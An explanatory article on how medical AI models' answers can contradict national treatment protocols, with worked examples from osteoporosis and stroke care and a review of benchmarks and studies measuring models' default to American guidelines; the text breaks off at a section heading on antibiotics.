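# When medical AI answers contradict national treatment protocols

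## What does it mean for a model's answer to contradict a national protocol?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words come next, using patterns from a very large body of text. Most people know these models through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors use them too, sometimes without knowing it. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of models on Australian medical rules, describes models running inside transcription tools, inbox assistants and decision-support software. In Epstein's experience as a general practitioner, vendors rarely tell a practice which model its software contains.

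Every health system has some mixture of treatment guidelines, vaccination schedules, lists of approved drugs and conditions for subsidy. Together these make up a country's national protocol, whether or not any given part of it binds the doctor. Regulatory non-alignment is a label for a model's answer that is defensible under some guidance, such as good international or American guidelines, but contradicts the national protocol that applies to the patient. The label is descriptive and has no legal standing. It can apply even in a country where the protocol is only advice and a doctor who followed the answer would break no rule.

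The relevant protocol is the one in force where the patient is treated, and the language of the question is a poor guide to where that is. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Many medical questions, such as how a drug acts on the body, have the same answer everywhere, but each country decides whom to screen for cancer and when.

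Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) had to define a contradiction to compare American brain-imaging guidelines with those of other countries in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*. They counted a conflict when two guidelines disagreed about whether to scan, which kind of scan to use, when to do it, or how to set it up technically. If only one guideline made a recommendation on a point, they did not count a conflict.

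### Who writes clinical guidelines

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations on diagnosis or treatment, written by a professional society, government health body or international organisation. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, say that guidelines typically take years to write, sometimes run to hundreds of pages and usually include decision trees for treatment. *Clinical Practice Guidelines in an Era of Accountability, Saudi Arabia* cites the US Institute of Medicine's definition, under which the recommendations should rest on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and drawbacks of the alternatives.

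That second requirement allows much besides trial results. When the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), France's national health authority, prepared its 2025 guide to stroke care, its staff searched ten years of literature and drew on earlier French recommendations and international ones. They then consulted experts, patients' representatives and regional health agencies on organisational questions that the recommendations did not cover or that needed adapting to France, according to HAS's *Guide du parcours de santé* (2025).

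A Saudi panel on rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, separated evidence from local judgment almost completely. *Recommendations for the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis in Saudi Arabia* explains that the panel started from American guidance and reused the American evidence reports without formally updating the literature search. The panel chose five recommendations to reopen by asking whether the treatment would differ in Saudi Arabia in its feasibility, acceptability, use of resources, effect on equity or place in current practice.

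### Why countries with the same evidence disagree

Some of the disagreement concerns the evidence. Panels that write in different years have different trials to read. Where good trials are missing, panels rely on expert opinion, and experts differ. Two panels can also reach different recommendations from the same studies because they grade evidence differently. *Consistency of recommendations for pharmacotherapy of rheumatoid arthritis* lists all of these as likely reasons why arthritis guidelines differ, along with differences in values, populations and drug policy.

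Diseases vary from place to place. Fractures are more common in some countries than in others, so the same risk factors imply a different risk. An antibiotic that cures an infection in one country may fail in another where resistance has spread, so the recommended first choice also differs.

National protocols also depend on what a health system can supply. *Contextualizing guidelines for the health system of Cyprus* describes how panels adapting British guidelines removed recommendations on drugs, services and care pathways that were not marketed or offered in Cyprus. The panels also converted thresholds and doses into the units that Cypriot laboratories use. Where a British recommendation rested on its cost-effectiveness in the National Health Service, they looked at Cypriot costs instead. A model that recommended one of the missing drugs to a doctor in Nicosia would be giving advice that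 is sound in Britain but doesn't fit what Cyprus can supply.

Funding can also determine the correct answer more directly. In Australia, the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme subsidises many medicines only for patients who meet stated conditions. Whether a patient can get a drug at the subsidised price depends on the current schedule and cannot be worked out from pharmacology.

### Osteoporosis: the same disease, different thresholds

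National guidelines can differ even when they agree on the basics, as with osteoporosis, a loss of bone density and structure that makes fractures more likely. Cortet, Guañabens and colleagues (2024), in *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, compared ten national guidelines from five European countries. All ten defined the disease in the same way and recommended broadly the same classes of drug, but they differed on how to judge who is at enough risk to treat and on the conditions for reimbursement.

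In the United States, doctors use FRAX, a calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year probability of fracture from about ten facts about the patient. They enter bone density as a T-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average for healthy young adults. The Bone Health and Osteoporosis Foundation recommends drugs for anyone who has broken a hip or a vertebra or has a T-score of −2.5 or lower. For patients with moderately low density (a T-score between −1.0 and −2.5), it recommends drugs once the ten-year risk reaches 20% for a major fracture (hip, spine, upper arm or forearm) or 3% for a hip fracture. A cost-benefit analysis helped set those numbers, according to *Updates on the Role of DXA*.

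The German guideline, issued by the DVO, an umbrella body for bone-research societies in German-speaking countries, uses a method that differs at nearly every step. The current edition replaced ten-year risk with the risk of a hip or vertebral fracture within three years (Pfeil and Lange, 2024, *Update DVO-Leitlinie 2023*). The doctor works from a list of weighted risk factors, which Bui and colleagues put at about 50. They include a fall in the past year (which FRAX omits), Parkinson's disease and long use of certain stomach-acid drugs. If a patient has several, the doctor generally multiplies the weights of the two strongest. Treatment begins at a three-year risk of 3%, usually with a drug that slows bone loss. From 5% the doctor may consider a drug that builds new bone, and from 10% that kind of drug should come first.

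A three-year risk and a ten-year risk are not directly comparable, but Bischoff, Sewerin and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Low Bone Density and Fracture Risk*, cite two studies that translated the DVO's treatment threshold into FRAX terms. For women, the threshold was about 10% for a major fracture and 2.6% for a hip fracture. For men, it was 6.7% and 2.1%. These figures are far below the American threshold of 20% for major fractures and a little below the 3% for hip fractures.

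A hypothetical woman in Hanover has moderately low bone density, no earlier fracture, and a ten-year risk of 12% for a major fracture and 2% for a hip fracture. She does not need a drug under the American thresholds, but she does under the German-equivalent threshold for major fractures. If a model advises her doctor to wait, its advice would be sound in the United States but contradicts the threshold for Germany.

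Patients like her were not rare in the one small group that Bischoff and colleagues studied. Of 58 German hospital patients with an inflammatory disease of the spine, 15 had a major-fracture risk between 10% and 20%, and none had a risk above 20%. Some of the 15 may have qualified for treatment under the American hip-fracture threshold anyway, so treatment would probably change for fewer than 15.

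"German-speaking" is also a loose description, because Austria's own guideline, *Osteoporosis* (2024), tells doctors to use an Austrian version of FRAX. Britain uses FRAX too, but its treatment threshold rises with age up to 70. Until then, a patient qualifies at the risk level of a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture. *The 2024 UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* explains that this approach rests on a cost-effectiveness analysis. A model can therefore name the right calculator but apply the wrong country's threshold.

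### Acute stroke: which scanner first

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and a drug that dissolves the clot can limit the damage if the patient gets it quickly. A minority of strokes come from bleeding, and the same drug could be disastrous for those patients, so doctors scan the brain before they treat. They can use CT, which builds an image from X-rays and is fast and widely available, or MRI, which takes longer but shows early damage more clearly.

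According to Bazerbachi and colleagues, American protocols put CT first to rule out bleeding and start the clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean pathways favour early MRI, which helps doctors find the cause of the stroke and predict how the patient will fare. *Stroke* (2025), from the French authority HAS, calls for priority access to brain imaging at any hour, "with MRI scans being favoured wherever possible". The American guideline agrees that imaging is urgent and gives emergency brain imaging its strongest class of recommendation, as Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026) shows.

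The evidence favours MRI but doesn't settle the matter. In *Efficacy and safety of magnetic resonance imaging- vs. computed tomography-guided reperfusion*, Afreen, Sámano Sánchez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies with 27,313 patients. In the pooled results, patients whose doctors used MRI were 28% more likely to be living independently after 90 days and 28% less likely to have died. But most of the studies were not randomised, and the patients who got MRI often differed from those who got CT. In the largest study, from Austria, the advantages in independence and survival were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for such differences. In a Swiss randomised trial of 405 patients, more of the MRI group lived independently (65.5% against 56.4%), even though MRI delayed the clot-dissolving drug by about 21 minutes. Afreen and colleagues decline to call MRI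 definitively superior, and a panel could reasonably choose either scanner on this evidence.

Whether a national protocol chooses CT or MRI will depend a lot on the hospitals it is written for. Africa has on average about one MRI scanner per million people, compared with nearly 20 in Europe, according to *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa*, and several African countries have no CT or no MRI. Where MRI is available, hospitals build their routines around it, including who meets the ambulance, which room is kept free and when the neurologist sees the images. This is why Bazerbachi and colleagues think that a model with the wrong default disrupts an organised sequence of care as well as suggesting a second-best test.

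Some answers contradict a protocol more than others. "Wherever possible" allows a French hospital to use CT when its MRI scanner is occupied or broken. An answer that recommends CT without qualification ignores a national preference, which is milder than breaking a prohibition. The osteoporosis conflict is sharper because the patient is either above or below the threshold.

### How far a protocol binds the doctor

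National protocols vary in legal force at least as much as in medical content. NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England, expects professionals to take its guidelines fully into account, but following them is not mandatory. But when a NICE technology appraisal recommends a drug, the National Health Service in England must fund it.

Kaul and Khurshid write that American guidelines do not bind doctors either, even as a minimum standard of care. They can still be used as evidence in court, where following a guideline may protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not prove malpractice. The official label of an American drug is a legal document, but it restricts how the manufacturer may market the drug. Doctors may still prescribe it for other purposes, and in some fields such off-label use makes up 30% to 80% of all prescribing. In France, according to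 Bazerbachi and colleagues, malpractice is judged by what a reasonable clinician working in France would do, which gives local practice some legal weight even where no statute imposes it.

Rules about payment and professional conduct are usually stricter. Australian doctors have to meet the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme's subsidy conditions, Medicare's billing rules and the obligations that the regulator Ahpra oversees under the National Law. Epstein notes that a wrong answer about these can deny a patient a subsidised prescription or expose the clinician to a compliance finding.

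In Russia, Article 37 of the federal law on health protection (No. 323-FZ) requires providers to deliver care "on the basis of" clinical guidelines, under a 2018 amendment that took effect in stages from 2022. The same article requires every medical organisation to follow the health ministry's procedures for organising care, but requires providers only to take the ministry's standards of care into account. "On the basis of" falls between these two requirements in strength, which leaves room for argument about how far a doctor may depart from a guideline for a particular patient. Even so, an American answer that contradicts a Russian guideline raises a legal question that it would not raise in England.

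### Four kinds of wrong answer

A model can get a national rule wrong without borrowing from abroad. Epstein's Australian test contains four kinds of error:

- **Another country's rule.** Asked about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, some models gave the antibiotic dose from foreign guidance.
- **A superseded local rule.** Asked about a vaccine recommendation that had recently changed, most models gave the earlier Australian version.
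- **The general rule for a group that has its own.** Some answers gave Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients the value that applies to the rest of the population.
- **An invented rule.** Some answers contained a value that, after a check of primary sources, appeared in no rule at all.

Only the foreign antibiotic dose is regulatory non-alignment in the strict sense, because a health authority or medical society currently recommends it and a doctor in that country could properly prescribe it. Nobody recommends the old vaccine rule any more. The general rule is correct for other patients, but its protocol makes an exception for this one. No health authority or medical society ever recommended the invented rule.

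An answer can be both outdated and foreign, for example when it gives a rule that one country has dropped but its neighbour keeps. The classification also depends on the answer key, the reference answers used to mark the model. Epstein's key was out of date on one question, about how long to continue preventive treatment after rheumatic fever. Six answers that gave the current Australian rule were classed as foreign until Epstein corrected the key.

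A low score on a country's rules is therefore weak evidence that a model favours foreign ones. Among the wrong answers that Epstein could classify, those matching superseded Australian rules outnumbered those matching foreign rules three to one. A test that marks answers only against the local rule mixes all four kinds together unless someone traces each wrong answer to its source. Bazerbachi and colleagues avoided this by having two reviewers compare each answer with both of the conflicting guidelines. Answers that recommended the wrong scan, or one that does not exist, were recorded as following neither, which separated mistakes from answers that followed the American guideline.

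## How can a model score well overall and still contradict local protocols?

Bazerbachi and colleagues compared each answer with two conflicting guidelines, but few tests do this. Most use a single answer key from an examining board, a medical society or a panel of doctors. The choice of source rarely matters, because most medical questions have the same answer in every country. A model can therefore contradict a national protocol nearly every time that protocol differs from foreign guidance and still get a high score.

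### A worked example

In this invented example, a test has 1,000 questions. Two guidelines, one from the patient's country and one from abroad, agree on 900 of them, and the model gets 855 of those right. The other 100 are divergent cases, on which the two guidelines recommend different things. On these, the model gives the foreign answer 70 times, the local answer 20 times, and an answer that fits neither guideline 10 times.

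| Answer key | Right on the 900 shared questions | Right on the 100 divergent cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign guideline | 855 | 70 | 92.5% |
| Local guideline | 855 | 20 | 87.5% |

On the questions where the country matters, the model gave the local answer only 20% of the time. A hospital manager who saw both scores might overlook this problem because they differ by only five percentage points.

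The same arithmetic works for any test of this kind. Let D be the share of questions that are divergent cases, and A the model's accuracy on all the other questions. Let L be the share of divergent cases in which the model gives the local answer, and F the share in which it gives the foreign one. Then:

- Local score = (1 − D) × A + D × L
- Foreign score = (1 − D) × A + D × F
- Foreign score minus local score = D × (F − L)

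In the example, the difference is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.2), which is 0.05 or five points.

The gap between the two scores cannot be larger than D. If only 2% of a test's questions are divergent cases, a model that always gives the foreign answer scores two points below an otherwise identical model that always gives the local one. Readers could easily attribute a difference that small to chance.

Improvement on the shared questions can make the problem even harder to see. Suppose a new version of the model gets all 900 of them right and answers the 100 divergent cases exactly as before. Its score on the local key rises from 87.5% to 92%, but it still gives the local answer in only 20 of the divergent cases.

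The overall score also can't tell us how often a model gives the local answer in divergent cases. A model could get 87.5% on the local key by answering 97.2% of the shared questions correctly and never giving the local answer in a divergent case, or by answering 86.1% of the shared questions correctly and always giving it. Even the two scores together aren't enough, because 92.5% and 87.5% would also fit a model that gave the foreign answer 50 times and never gave the local one. To find out, someone has to identify the divergent cases and mark them separately.

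D also depends on the mix of questions, which may be very different in a clinic. If 40% of the questions in a specialist clinic were divergent cases, the model in the example would agree with the local guideline only 65% of the time.

### What the well-known tests use as a key

MedQA, one of the best-known medical tests for language models, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. They come from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, according to *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The English questions are from the American exams. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports that models have reached about 99% on exams of this kind.

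A 99% score on an American answer key should not reassure a doctor in another country. Suppose that a tenth of the questions had a different correct answer in France. To score 99%, a model would have to give the American answer to at least 90% of those questions. The real share may be much smaller, since exams tend to stick to settled knowledge. A model that gives American answers on an American exam might also switch if the question said that the patient was in Lyon, but the exam score doesn't measure this.

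*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on cancer care, with an explicitly American answer key. It uses 55 decision trees for 17 kinds of cancer from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Language models invented a patient for each route through a tree, and the correct answer is the recommendation at the end of that route. This produced 16,000 questions, of which 7,747 passed a quality check. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 25 models tested without help, at 64.4%. Newer models have since replaced all 25, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

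The wrong options in MedGUIDE come from the same American decision tree as the right one. A model that would otherwise give a European recommendation could choose it only if it also appeared elsewhere in that tree. If it didn't, the model would have to pick an American option, and the result would look like an ordinary mistake.

Other tests use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of free-text health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. The MedHELM team thinks these rubrics reward exhaustive and cautious answers. A physician can write a local rule into a rubric, but the total score combines the points for that rule with all the other points from 5,000 conversations. The formula above still applies, with rubric points in place of questions.

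MedHELM has 37 tests of work ranging from diagnosis to billing, and is meant to reflect a clinician's daily tasks better than exam questions do. Where a question has a fixed answer, the model has to match it. For open-ended tasks, a jury of three language models rates each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement).

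More realistic tasks have the same problem with answer keys, because accuracy still has to be judged by some country's guidance. MedHELM's clinical knowledge questions include both MedQA and HeadQA, which draws on Spanish exams for specialist health posts. An average score across American and Spanish keys doesn't measure agreement with either country's protocol.

### A multilingual test with one key

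HealMed keeps the same correct answer in every language, though it looks more international than the others. It has 1,000 items in each of nine languages, including Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and 23 physicians and other medical experts from nine countries and regions worked on it. Two experts checked every translation against the English original for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

Translating exam questions is a good test of whether a model understands Zulu, because the medical content stays the same while the language changes. But a question from a Spanish exam keeps the answer that was correct in Spain when it is translated into Thai. On the questions with fixed answers, the five proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Those scores measure how well medical competence carries over into the three languages, not whether the models know the guidelines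 of Thailand, Kenya or South Africa.

Chen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.5, mark the answers to open-ended questions. It gave each answer five scores from 1 to 5, including one for "clinical consensus". The top score goes to an answer that is "fully aligned with scientific and clinical consensus", but the instructions don't specify whose consensus. In acute stroke, where the preferred scanner differs between French and American protocols, GPT-5.5 would have to choose one country's preference or accept both.

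Another of the five scores measures agreement with a reference answer. Half of the open-ended items are questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The reference answers to these questions come from health-information sources that the test's description calls trusted.

GPT-5.5's instructions mention geography once, in a list with age, sex, pregnancy and other factors that could make advice unsuitable for a patient. GPT-5.5 flags any such problem it finds, but the flag doesn't affect the overall score. It flagged fewer than 3% of answers in every group of languages. This is weak evidence that the answers suited local protocols, because GPT-5.5 had no local guideline to compare them with and was told to answer "no" unless it found evidence of a problem.

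### Early studies of chatbots' health advice

Doctors have also run many smaller studies, usually on one disease. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, searched the literature in October 2023 and found 137 of them. Nearly all tested old versions of ChatGPT, so their accuracy figures are long out of date, but some of the same weaknesses in their methods appear in newer work.

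Only 21 of the 137 studies graded the answers against clinical guidelines. In 89, the investigators judged the answers by their own opinion and cited no reference. Those opinions probably reflect local practice, since doctors learn the habits of the places where they train, but a reader can't look them up or compare them with a national protocol.

Only five studies reported where the investigators were when they questioned the chatbot, so it is hard to know which country's rules should have applied, or whether a product that tailors its answers to the user's location had done so. Only 16 studies described any blinding of the people grading the answers, and only one fully described the model version. As Huo and colleagues point out, other researchers could not have reproduced the experiments.

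### Three newer studies

Three studies from 2026 have clearer reference standards, but for different reasons they still can't show whether a model follows the patient's national protocol.

The first study, *Oropharyngeal cancer management in the era of artificial intelligence for optimal decision-making* (De Castro, Dedivitis and colleagues, 2026), concerns cancer of the part of the throat behind the mouth. The researchers work in São Paulo and Santos, Brazil, but they used the American NCCN guideline as the standard for correct answers. They wrote seven questions, one for each patient group in the guideline, and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, which produced 28 answers. ChatGPT-4o then listed the differences from the guideline, and three surgeons agreed on a verdict for each answer.

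The paper reports that 21 of the 28 answers (75%) substantially agreed with the guideline and three directly contradicted it. The remaining four differed in how much useful detail they contained. The count of contradictions is uncertain because one of the paper's tables shows a single contradictory answer and another marks six.

In an unusual design, De Castro and colleagues told the chatbots to answer only from peer-reviewed articles and not to use the NCCN guideline. The 75% therefore measures how often answers based on the research literature matched the American recommendation, or something closer to recall if the chatbots used the guideline anyway. In either case, it doesn't measure how well the answers fit Brazilian protocols.

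In *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, Yasser, Barakat and colleagues (2026) used three guidelines at once to test five models from 2025 on anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and very aggressive disease. Three experienced cancer surgeons rated each model's answers to 70 questions from 1 to 5. Median accuracy ranged from 4.0 for ChatGPT 4.1 to 4.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the surgeons' agreement on accuracy was only moderate.

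Two of the guidelines were American and one was European. They agreed on the main principles of treatment but differed on some specifics, such as when to operate on one advanced stage of the disease and how much radiation to give. Where they differed, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with any of the three. This rule is fair for catching answers that no guideline supports, but it hides regulatory non-alignment because a model gets full credit for following an American guideline when the patient is European. In the invented example, the same rule would give the model 94.5%, higher than its score on either key alone.

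Yasser and colleagues, in Mansoura, Egypt, also told the surgeons to judge by the published guidelines and set aside local practice. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it also meant they didn't measure how well the answers fit Egyptian practice. The models' instructions allowed them to answer "I don't know", but none did so in any of the 350 answers. All their errors were therefore confident errors, meaning that the model gave a wrong answer instead of saying it didn't know.

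The third study reports much lower agreement, and its headline figure is easy to misread. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 13,614 Korean patients diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025, the researchers gave the records to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. They supplied American and European guidelines from the time of each diagnosis, told the models to follow them, and noted when two newer drug treatments had become available in Korea.

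The models' recommendations matched the treatment the patient had received in only 26.8% to 32.7% of cases. This figure measures agreement with Korean doctors' decisions, not with any guideline. The paper mentions no Korean guideline, so we can't tell from it whether the doctors were following one when their treatment differed from the models' advice.

The doctors may have had other reasons for choosing differently from ChatGPT. For 1,682 patients with early-stage liver cancer, ChatGPT recommended surgery where the doctors had either destroyed the tumour with heat or blocked its blood supply. Early-stage patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's advice tended to have weaker livers, which makes surgery riskier. The records also lacked detail on where in the liver a tumour lay and did not include what the patient wanted.

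Survival rates don't show whether the models or the doctors chose better treatments either. Among patients with early-stage cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation had a death rate about 26% lower than the others, after adjustment for other differences. Among patients with advanced cancer, those whose treatment matched had a death rate 65% higher. For advanced cancer, the models usually recommended drugs that act on the whole body or care to relieve symptoms, while doctors often treated the tumour directly if the patient's liver still worked well. The patients whose treatment matched were therefore sicker to begin with, and Yang and colleagues think this selection explains the pattern better than the quality of the advice.

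### Why one key cannot separate ignorance from loyalty

A model's answer can contradict a guideline because the model hasn't learned the recommendation or because it is following a different one. If a test uses a single answer key, both kinds of answer get the same mark.

In the throat cancer study, for example, ChatGPT recommended radiotherapy after surgery more broadly than the NCCN does. The NCCN lets doctors simply observe some patients who have cancer in one lymph node and no other warning signs. ChatGPT may have lacked information about this exception, or it may have been repeating an older edition, another country's guideline or the conclusion of a trial. De Castro and colleagues compared the answer with only one guideline, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

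The chatbots' 75% agreement with the NCCN is not evidence that they follow American guidelines over others. If American, European and Brazilian guidelines all recommend the same operation, a chatbot that recommends it agrees with all three.

The distinction can change which model a hospital should choose. In another invented test of 100 questions, American and French guidelines agree on 75 and differ on 25. One model gets only 50 of the shared questions right but gives the American answer to all 25 of the others. A second model gets all 75 shared questions right and gives the French answer to the other 25. Both score 75% on the American key, but on the French key the first scores 50% and the second 100%.

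Asking the model to explain its answer may not help much. Li and colleagues describe a question about a 16-year-old with a bone cancer that had spread to the lungs. Scans after treatment showed the lung tumours had gone, and the next step in the NCCN guidelines was to consider radiation to both lungs. GPT-4.1 chose to continue chemotherapy instead. Its explanation was fluent and mentioned real dangers of lung radiation, including damage to the heart, but it named no guideline, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model was following other guidance or making up reasons for a guess.

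A model's wrong answer about a local protocol may come from a gap in its knowledge or from following another guideline. To distinguish these causes, researchers need questions on which two guidelines differ and an answer key for each, as in tests built on conflicting guidelines. A test of one country's rules can partly distinguish them if someone traces each wrong answer to its source, as Epstein did in Australia.

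## When two countries' guidelines conflict, whose does a model follow?

The test by Bazerbachi and colleagues consists entirely of cases where guidelines diverge, and in November 2026 researchers at Google published a much larger test based on the same idea. Two smaller studies, on antibiotics and bowel cancer screening, gave models the same patient cases for several countries and scored the answers against each country's guidance. In the results below, the researchers gave the models no guideline text and did not ask them to search the web.

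### Thirty conflicts over brain scans

Two neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital searched hospital cases for situations where an American medical society and one from elsewhere gave conflicting advice about a scan. They then wrote 30 fictitious patient cases, each based on one of these conflicts. The guidelines came from 18 societies in the United States, France, Britain, Canada and Europe as a whole.

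The choice between CT and MRI in acute stroke is one such conflict. *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage* (Bazerbachi, 2026), the medical thesis that contains the study, describes two more. French law requires a confirmatory test before doctors declare brain death, even when a bedside examination has already settled the diagnosis. In the United States, doctors need such a test only if they can't make the diagnosis at the bedside, and the recommended tests differ. A French doctor who skipped the test on American advice would break the law. The other, much milder conflict concerns follow-up scans for multiple sclerosis, where the French protocol always includes a type of MRI image that is optional in the North American protocol.

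The researchers first gave each model only the clinical scenario. GPT-o3 (OpenAI, United States), Mistral Large (Mistral AI, France) and DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, China) each gave the American answer in 27 of the 30 cases. When the researchers translated the cases into French, GPT-o3 gave the American answer in 26, DeepSeek R1 in 25 and Mistral Large in 24. A second run of each experiment produced similar results. With only 30 cases, a result of 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

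When a question in English mentions no country or guideline, a model has to guess which guidance applies, and American guidance is a reasonable guess. The 27 out of 30 therefore shows what these models did by default. The French results are harder to defend, because few doctors who write in French work under American guidelines, yet switching to French changed only one to three answers per model.

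Mistral Large's results suggest that a model from a French developer doesn't necessarily default to French guidelines. DeepSeek R1's results are weaker evidence about the effect of a model's home country than they seem, because none of the guidelines was Chinese. Every case included an American guideline, so the study can't show which guidance the models would follow if two European countries, such as Britain and France, disagreed.

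### What changed when the question named a guideline

Bazerbachi and colleagues then told the models which guideline to use. They asked about each case twice, once naming the American guideline and once naming the other, so each model answered 60 questions. They later added MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. The figures in this table are out of 30, and the last two columns are for questions in English.

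| Model | American answer, no guideline named (English) | American answer, no guideline named (French) | Correct when told to use the American guideline | Correct when told to use the other guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 27 | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27 | 25 | 26 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 24 | 24 | 9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 1 |

GPT-o3 was right on 76.7% of the questions that named an American guideline and 36.7% of those that named a non-American one. The gap was wider for DeepSeek R1 (86.7% against 30%) and Mistral Large (80% against 30%). These gaps are stronger evidence of a problem than the default answers are, because the questions specified which guideline to use.

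Naming the guideline had some effect. The three larger models gave the non-American answer in at most three of the 30 English cases without the name, and in nine to eleven with it. Oddly, the American answer was slightly less common when the American guideline was named, which could easily be chance. It could also mean the models had learned American practice in general better than they had learned which document recommends what.

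The accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers followed the American guideline. But many of the errors probably happened because the models failed to recall the right guideline, since the same three models got at least 80% of the non-American questions right when given the relevant guideline's full text.

Doctors don't follow imaging guidelines perfectly either. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite an audit of seven European countries in which adherence ranged from 58% to 86%. The comparison is rough because the audit covered ordinary referrals, not cases chosen because guidelines conflict. Even so, 30% to 37% is low next to those figures.

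MedGemma did worst. In English it never gave the non-American answer by default, and in 11 of the 30 cases its answer fitted neither guideline. It did a little better in French when told which guideline to use, with 16 correct answers for American guidelines and five for the others. Bazerbachi and colleagues infer from this that specialised medical models may be worse at following guidelines. But MedGemma has only 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with DeepSeek R1's 671 billion, so its size may explain the result just as well as its medical training.

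The three larger models came out between November 2024 and April 2025, and the researchers questioned them in March and April 2025. The models' developers have since released several generations of better models. The study found a strong default to American guidelines in models from three continents, but a hospital can't use that result to judge how strong the default is in a model it might buy today.

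### Google's 731 pairs of patients

Much newer evidence comes from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that doctors consult on diagnosis and treatment. Some of its topics have both a US edition and an International edition. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between the two editions of 82 such topics as a test.

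Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's own models, compared the two editions of each topic and listed the differences that would change what a doctor does, such as a different threshold, first-choice drug or maximum dose. It had instructions to ignore differences in wording, units and drug names, such as American "acetaminophen" and British "paracetamol". In a separate pass, it checked each difference against the full text of both editions and discarded any that were doubtful or trivial.

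The model then generated a patient for each remaining difference, with details that matched the exact point on which the editions disagree. It wrote two versions of each patient, one in the United States and one in another country, such as the United Kingdom. Each version had a reference answer stating what that country's edition recommends and which alternative to avoid.

In one pair, the patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and few other risk factors. QRISK3, a British calculator, puts her ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease at 4.5%. The US edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows NICE and recommends routinely offering one only when the ten-year risk is at least 10%. The correct plan therefore includes a statin if she lives in the United States but not if she lives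 in Britain.

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven models from the smaller and cheaper end of Google's range, two Flash Lite and five Flash, on all 731 pairs. The models received the patient's location and had to write a diagnosis and a full management plan. Each model answered every question five times. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the plans against the reference answer on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counted as agreement.

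All seven models did better on the US versions than on the International ones, by 11.1 percentage points on average. Other averages in the paper imply scores of about 69% and 58%. The questions were evidently hard in both versions, since nearly a third of the plans fell short of the top grade even in the US ones.

These scores allow a rough comparison with the brain-scan study, where the American answer prevailed nine times out of ten. Here, about 42% of the International answers failed to match the International edition. Even if all of those had followed the US edition, the models would still have agreed with the International edition more often.

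On the International cases, Bergamaschi and colleagues noticed that a model might use British terms and still apply thresholds more typical of the United States. For example, it might write about calling 999 for an ambulance, or recommend Hartmann's solution, a drip fluid that Americans would know as lactated Ringer's. The researchers don't say how often this happened. Even if it is rare, doctors can't rely on British vocabulary as a sign that the model has used British guidance.

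A preference for American rules is only one possible explanation for the 11.1-point gap. The International versions may be harder, and the score records only whether an answer matched its own region's edition. Marking the International answers against the US edition as well would show how many of them followed it. This would require no new reference answers, because every pair already has one for each edition.

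The International edition draws on British, European, Australasian and American guidelines, so it doesn't represent any one country's protocol. A plan that suits a patient in Leeds could in principle lose marks for departing from it. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect rich countries. We can therefore learn little from the test about a clinic in Kenya or Bolivia, where the available drugs and the common diseases differ much more.

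Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the answers, but it also found the differences, wrote the patient cases and was one of the seven models tested. Its grades matched doctors' ratings exactly on 89% of a separate set of 200 answers, but the researchers had tuned its instructions on those same answers, all of which concerned US editions. Nobody has done a similar check of its grading of the International answers, which Bergamaschi and colleagues recommend. If the grader also favors American answers, it may have accepted some of them in the International versions, and the true gap would be larger than 11 points.

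Divergent cases may be uncommon. The researchers had 354 US topics and describe the 82 with a paired International edition as covering those where regional recommendations differ. If the rest contain no important differences, fewer than a quarter of all topics have any. The share of divergent cases among ordinary patients would then probably be smaller still, because two editions that differ on one threshold usually match on most other recommendations.

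### Antibiotics in four countries

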